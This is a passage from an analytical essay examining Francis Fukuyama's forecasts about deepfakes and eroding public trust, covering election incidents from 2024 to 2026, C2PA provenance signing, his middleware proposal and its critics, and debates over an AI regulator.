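This fake was unusually easy to refute. Biden's staff could say that he had not recorded the message, and a regulator had authority over whoever sent it. The Slovak clip was harder to refute because it seemed to capture a private conversation, so listeners had to decide whether to believe the supposed speakers' denials. The damage a fake does therefore depends partly on whether the public accepts a denial, which can't be measured by counting deepfakes.

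### Could trust fall while votes stay the same?

Fukuyama's forecast was mainly about trust. A fake that changes no votes may still make people a little less willing to believe the next genuine recording. These small losses of trust could build up over many elections, and a study of who won in 2024 would not detect them.

One incident that year shows how this might happen. Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of a large crowd at one of her rallies. As the Atlantic Council (2024) explained, the crowd was real, thousands of people had seen it, and journalists had taken their own pictures. Harris's plane showed no reflection of the crowd because it was angled away from it, though some people took the missing reflection as proof of fraud. Trump was trying to benefit from the liar's dividend, but a public rally with so many witnesses is about the easiest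 kind of event to prove real.

Simon and Altay doubt that such episodes will lead to general disbelief. People judge a video partly by who shows it to them, so many fakes might drive them towards sources they already trust. Photoshop caused similar fears, but people largely kept believing photographs. However, Simon and Altay also cite a small German experiment in which people who had seen deepfakes rated all types of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them the content was fake.

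Another source that Simon and Altay cite supports Fukuyama more than they acknowledge. An analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries found that people are good at recognising false news but too sceptical of true news. Simon and Altay use it to show that voters are not gullible. But if people already reject too much true news, becoming more sceptical could lead them to reject more true stories than false ones that they would otherwise have believed.

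A good way to test Fukuyama's view against Simon and Altay's would be to follow the same people for several years and regularly show them genuine and fake recordings, some with the name of an outlet they trust and some with no source. If Simon and Altay are right, people should become warier of the unsourced clips and continue to believe the outlets. If Fukuyama is right, belief in genuine recordings should fall even when they carry a trusted outlet's name, especially among people who have encountered many fakes. This would be better evidence than surveys showing a decline in trust, which Fukuyama himself argues began before generative AI existed. Researchers could also run an identical experiment every few years to see whether politicians get away with calling real footage fake more often.

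Such a study would also have to record which sources people trusted. Simon and Altay expect people to rely more on sources they consider authentic, and for some voters those will be partisan influencers. Each side could then trust its own sources as much as ever while agreeing with the other side on less and less. That would be evidence against universal distrust, but the problem Fukuyama has described since 2017 would remain.

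### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agreed that generative AI had not caused the catastrophe some people feared in 2024, but warned against taking this as a sign of stability. In October 2025, shortly before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake of a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won by a landslide. Because the fake imitated RTÉ, it depended on people still trusting an intermediary.

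In the same month, the campaign committee for Republican senators published an AI-made video of Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, speaking words that he had said only to a journalist. Because the video combined a real quotation with fake footage, it is hard to count as either a true or a false claim. By the following April, such material was common enough for The American Prospect to run an article titled *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

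Chatbots may turn out to matter more than deepfakes. Hendrix (2026) noted that millions of people now use them to find and create information about elections, in the introduction to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, an interview with Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice. The 2024 elections are a poor guide to chatbots' influence, because few people used them for news and their answers were restricted. In surveys that Simon and Altay cite, only 5% of people had used generative AI to get the latest news in 2024, and late in the American campaign Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions. When journalists and researchers tested five AI models in February 2024, the answers about the election were often inaccurate. Studies of deepfakes mostly leave out such errors.

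In November 2026, the Democrats won both the House and the Senate. In *End of History Doesn't Mean Civil Rights Gains Can't Be Lost*, the first part of a conversation for The UnPopulist, Dalmia (2026) asked Fukuyama to rate his delight from one to ten, and he chose ten. He wanted to wait for more analysis of why people had voted as they did, but he thought many former Trump voters had changed sides mainly because of inflation, the war and the tariffs. He attributed the Democrats' success in Texas largely to Hispanic voters.

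If he is right, the result is weak evidence about whether Americans share the same facts, because people notice prices for themselves when they shop. The loss of trusted intermediaries should matter least in an election about the cost of living.

In the second part, *Liberal Democracy Will Revive Because There Is No Better Alternative*, Fukuyama worried that pessimism about democracy could be "something of a self-fulfilling prophecy", because people who do not believe democracy has a future will not vote or support its institutions. His 2023 forecast could be self-fulfilling in a similar way. The public had heard months of warnings about AI deception before Trump dismissed the picture of Harris's crowd, and people who expect fakes everywhere are easier to persuade that a real photograph is fake.

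## What remedies does he propose, and would they work?

In 2023 Fukuyama proposed a reliable way to prove that a recording is genuine. This would help against fakes and against politicians who dismiss real footage. By then he had spent about three years promoting middleware, independent services that users choose to filter and rank what a platform shows them. In 2026 he also argued for an AI regulator.

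### Stamping the original

Fukuyama told Gould that countering deepfakes would require a technology for stamping an original photograph or video, so that people could follow its chain of custody. He called this an important potential use of blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers so that nobody can secretly alter old entries. He complained that far more work was going into making deepfakes than into antidotes. That summer, he and Fasting also discussed using AI itself to certify provenance, a verifiable record of a file's origin and later changes.

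Much of this technology already existed. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others had founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021 to write a common standard. It works like this for a photograph:

1. The camera records facts about the picture, such as the time and the device. (An AI image generator would record that it had made the image.)
2. The camera calculates a hash, a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters even one pixel.
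3. It signs the facts and the hash with a secret key. A certificate from a recognised authority links the key to the signer, such as the camera's maker.
4. If somebody crops or retouches the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a second signed record and keeps the first.
5. The viewer's browser or app recalculates the hash and checks the signatures. If somebody has changed the picture without recording it, the codes no longer match.

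None of this needs a blockchain, because the signatures work much like the certificates that secure websites use. A blockchain could add public proof that a file existed by a certain date, but it couldn't show that the scene in front of the camera was real.

A digital signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the scene it shows is real. A signed photograph of a screen playing a deepfake would pass every check. The signing process can also fail, as it did in 2025 when a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign an image it should have rejected, and Nikon revoked its certificates.

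Missing records are a more common problem. A screenshot doesn't include the record, and many platforms and messaging services remove it when they process an upload. The viewer then has a file with no record, which could be a deepfake or a genuine picture from an old phone. Software can sometimes recover the record by reading an invisible watermark or matching the picture against a database, but only if somebody set this up beforehand.

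Camera makers have moved faster than platforms. Leica sold the first camera with built-in C2PA signing in 2023, and Sony, Nikon and Canon added it to some professional models. In 2025, Google made signing automatic in the camera app of its Pixel 10 phone. But most cameras and phones in use at the start of 2026 still produced unsigned pictures, and few platforms showed the records prominently. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA records to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it was not real footage, and they had to open the video's description to see this. A California law from the same month requires large platforms to show such records from 2027 and forbids them from knowingly removing them.

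A signature may not persuade people who start from the conclusion they want. A person who thinks the press is lying can also think that the camera maker or the certificate authority is part of the deception. A certificate probably would not have persuaded anyone who still thought Harris's crowd was fake.

Signed provenance records could do more for people who have no strong view, and for courts, which already ask where evidence came from. They might also work better against pictures taken out of context than against deepfakes, because a signed date would expose an old photograph presented as new. But people may learn to treat unsigned recordings as suspect. A politician caught on a bystander's old phone could then point to the missing record, which would increase the liar's dividend.

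### Letting users choose the filter

Middleware is Fukuyama's most developed proposal, and it predates his warnings about deepfakes. The Stanford Program on Democracy and the Internet's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale* came from a group led by Fukuyama, which Stanford convened in January 2020. The group began by studying antitrust law but decided that the main danger was political. In the Foreign Affairs essay "How to Save Democracy from Technology" (2021), Fukuyama, Richman and Goel argued that the platforms' threat to democracy was far more alarming than any economic damage. Democracy Digest's *How to save democracy from technology* summarises their fear with the essay's comparison of the platforms' power to a gun left on a table, where somebody with worse intentions could pick it up.

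Fukuyama told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that big companies had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide which information to amplify or suppress. He wanted to move that decision to competing firms that users would choose.

For example, suppose the yoga follower from his essays chooses a fact-checking service run by a newspaper she trusts. Facebook would still collect the posts available to her and remove pornography and incitement to crime. It would then pass the rest to the service, which could move the QAnon material to the bottom of her feed or leave it out. She could switch to another service whenever she liked.

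Fukuyama (2021), in *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy*, rejected four alternatives: breaking up the platforms, regulating content, letting users take their data elsewhere, and tightening privacy law. He gave some of his reasons in a debate published by Hendrix (2021), *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy*. He argued that a break-up would take about ten years, and that one of the "baby Facebooks" would soon dominate again because people want to be where everyone else is. Moving data between platforms would be difficult because a "like" on one has no exact equivalent on another. He pointed out that Americans had spent 20 years trying to make medical records portable without success. Privacy law might protect established companies, which already hold a lot of data, from newer competitors.

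### What the critics said

The Journal of Democracy published four replies in July 2021. The most practical came from Daphne Keller, a Stanford colleague and former Google lawyer, who liked the idea but listed four problems that somebody would have to solve first (Keller, 2021, *The Future of Platform Power*). Fukuyama answered her and the other critics in the same issue (Fukuyama, 2021, *The Future of Platform Power*). Bluesky, a social network that opened to the public later, has tried something similar.

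| Problem | Keller's concern | Fukuyama's answer | Bluesky's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Newcomers would have to process huge amounts of platform data remotely | AI might let small firms do it, but he did not know | Outside developers can read the public stream of posts |
| Revenue | Without profit, few firms would offer the service | Regulation could make platforms share advertising revenue | It launched without advertising, so there was none to share |
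| Cost of judging content | Facebook used tens of thousands of moderators | Platforms should continue to moderate nonpolitical content | The company does basic moderation itself |
| Privacy | A user cannot consent on behalf of her friends | Services would not see posts that friends share privately | Most posts are public |

Keller thought Fukuyama's answer on privacy protected people but weakened middleware. On Facebook, a service might miss content from more than 80% of users, including a cousin's private claim that COVID-19 vaccines are a hoax. Giving the service access to that content would repeat the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an outside company obtained people's data without their consent. She also recalled that in the early 2000s the Internet Content Rating Association had hoped churches, charities and others would filter the web for their followers. None did, partly because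 the scheme gave them no way to make money.

The cost of judging content has probably fallen most since 2021. Language models can now read and sort posts that once would have required a large staff, so the technology Fukuyama fears may have made his remedy cheaper. But it doesn't give a service access to private posts.

The working group had first left open how deeply middleware would reach into the platforms, but in his reply to the critics, Fukuyama said he now thought that "only the lighter version" was politically feasible. That concession may matter more than any of the problems above. The lighter version might look like the labels Twitter had begun adding to posts, or like NewsGuard, a browser extension that rates the credibility of news sources. Facebook's algorithm would still send the yoga follower the QAnon post, and her service would add a warning. But Fukuyama had said the problem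 was the platforms' power to amplify, which a label does not remove.

The other critics doubted that middleware would reduce conspiracy theories and hate speech at all. Joan Donovan and Robert Faris supported giving users more control but thought Fukuyama had defined the problem too narrowly, according to their abstract (Donovan, 2021). In the debate that Hendrix published, Fukuyama called the doubt about conspiracy theories and hate speech the biggest objection and accepted much of it. He expected a "MAGA" provider to appear and amplify everything Trump said, and agreed that middleware would reinforce filter bubbles.

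Fukuyama replied that American law protects false and hurtful speech, so public policy cannot aim to remove it. He wanted to stop a few companies from spreading such speech on an enormous scale or silencing legitimate voices, as Facebook had reportedly done to critics of Modi in India. He also asked his critics how they would feel if somebody like Rupert Murdoch controlled Twitter, which Elon Musk bought the following year.

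That is a good argument for limiting the platforms' power, and Musk's purchase strengthened it. But it doesn't show that middleware would help people agree on facts. The yoga follower might welcome a fact-checker because she never asked for conspiracy theories, but someone who wants them would choose a different service. The 2020 election experiments also give little reason to expect a new feed to change minds, although the researchers didn't test a feed that users had chosen from a source they trusted, which is what Fukuyama proposes.

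### Middleware in practice

Any middleware company on a big platform risks losing access to the platform's data, or having to pay more for it, unless the law guarantees access. Just Security's *Enabling a Thriving Middleware Market* (2025) gives the example of Block Party, an app that let users clear trolls from their feeds on X, formerly Twitter. Block Party suspended that service in 2023 after the platform restricted access to its data and raised the price. The legal scholar Madhavi Singh, in research published by ProMarket, adds that a few firms could come to dominate middleware too. She wants the law to require platforms to provide access and to keep them separate from the services that filter their content.

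Bluesky avoids part of the problem because it was open from the start. It began as a project of Twitter's chief executive Jack Dorsey, and Tech Policy Press noted in 2021 that Fukuyama had cited it as a precedent. Since 2023, anyone has been able to write a program that selects and orders Bluesky's public posts. Users can switch between several of these custom feeds and subscribe to independent services that label or hide posts.

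This shows that the stronger version of middleware works technically on a network with tens of millions of accounts. It is weaker evidence about Facebook, where many posts are private and the company has strong reasons to keep control of the feed. People also often choose Bluesky over other networks for political reasons, so a wide choice of feeds there does little to bring them together with users of X.

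Richard Reisman, who chaired the 2021 debate, wants to extend the idea to AI agents. In a comment on Fukuyama's Persuasion essay about delegation, he proposed an open market in personal agents that serve the user instead of the company that built them. The agents would negotiate with other agents over what to do and which data to share, and independent auditors would check their loyalty. The proposal has become more relevant as people ask chatbots about elections, because the chatbot then selects the information they see. But an agent can be loyal to its user's wishes without correcting her mistakes. A person who wants to hear that an election was stolen might consider an agent disloyal for disagreeing.

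### Rules that arrive late

Fukuyama thinks regulation always lags behind technology, and his comparison of AI with printing and the religious wars that followed it reflects this view. He was more optimistic in *Francis Fukuyama on the Future of Technology and Democracy*, an article by CIPE, a business group that promotes democracy. He said societies had coped with radio and television even though dictators exploited both, and concluded that "tech-driven problems often have tech-driven solutions".

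The history of printing supports him only in part. Governments censored and licensed printers almost from the beginning, but this did not prevent the wars of religion. Peace came largely when rulers accepted that they could not impose one religion on everybody. Disagreement about who won an election is harder to live with than disagreement about salvation, because the two sides have to share a government.

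He also worried that limits on AI in Europe or the United States would let China pull ahead, and saw no way to avoid this without a global scheme. This is a serious objection to rules that slow the development of powerful models, but it hardly applies to rules on deepfakes. A country does not fall behind technologically by punishing a fraudulent robocall or requiring platforms to keep provenance records.

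His essay *We Need an AI Regulator* appeared in 2026 at Persuasion, where readers discussed it as a security issue. One feared that democracies would adopt authoritarian methods, such as approving models before release, once they saw AI's capabilities as a national threat. Another asked how AI could possibly eliminate humanity. Nobody mentioned deepfakes or election lies, which suggests that the regulator he wants is mainly meant to control dangerous capabilities.

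That would fit his earlier views. In his 2021 reply he rejected regulating political content as unrealistic in the United States, though he thought it could work in countries such as Germany and Denmark, where people trusted government more. He asked whether Congress would ever let officials suppress doubts about an election's fairness.

A comparison about biotechnology that he made with Fasting offers another reason to separate the two tasks. Inspectors can monitor nuclear weapons because making the fuel requires large industrial plants, whereas a gene-editing laboratory fits inside a shipping container, and oversight depends on its users following norms voluntarily. The most powerful AI models are more like nuclear plants, since few companies can afford to train them. Software for making fakes is more like the laboratory, so a regulator that watches the big developers closely could still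 miss a propagandist using a laptop.

It is also difficult to decide who should control the regulator. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's most powerful models. Froman treats this as a de facto ban in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under the White House. Fukuyama himself warned in 2024 that Trump might use the government against critical media, and an agency with power over disinformation would give a president another way to do that.

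### Could any of this bring back shared sources?

Fukuyama comes closest to rebuilding an intermediary in an example from the 2021 debate. A group of universities could fund an organisation to rate the academic credibility of websites, then require students and staff on their networks to use its ratings. Everyone on campus would get the same ratings, including people who would have preferred different ones.

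The service would create a common source by removing the choice that makes middleware attractive elsewhere. No democracy could impose such a service on all its citizens without taking the kind of power over speech that Fukuyama opposes. It would also help only people who already accept universities as judges, and many American conservatives do not.

Provenance could help surviving intermediaries. If RTÉ had signed its bulletins and platforms had displayed the signatures, Irish viewers could have checked whether the report of Connolly's withdrawal came from the broadcaster. The signatures would protect existing trust in RTÉ, but they would not persuade anyone who thinks RTÉ lies.

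New institutions may eventually earn that kind of trust, as older ones did. The first scientific journals appeared in 1665, about two centuries after Gutenberg began printing. Fukuyama told Gould that society can take decades to catch up with a technology, and that with deepfakes "we may not have that much time".
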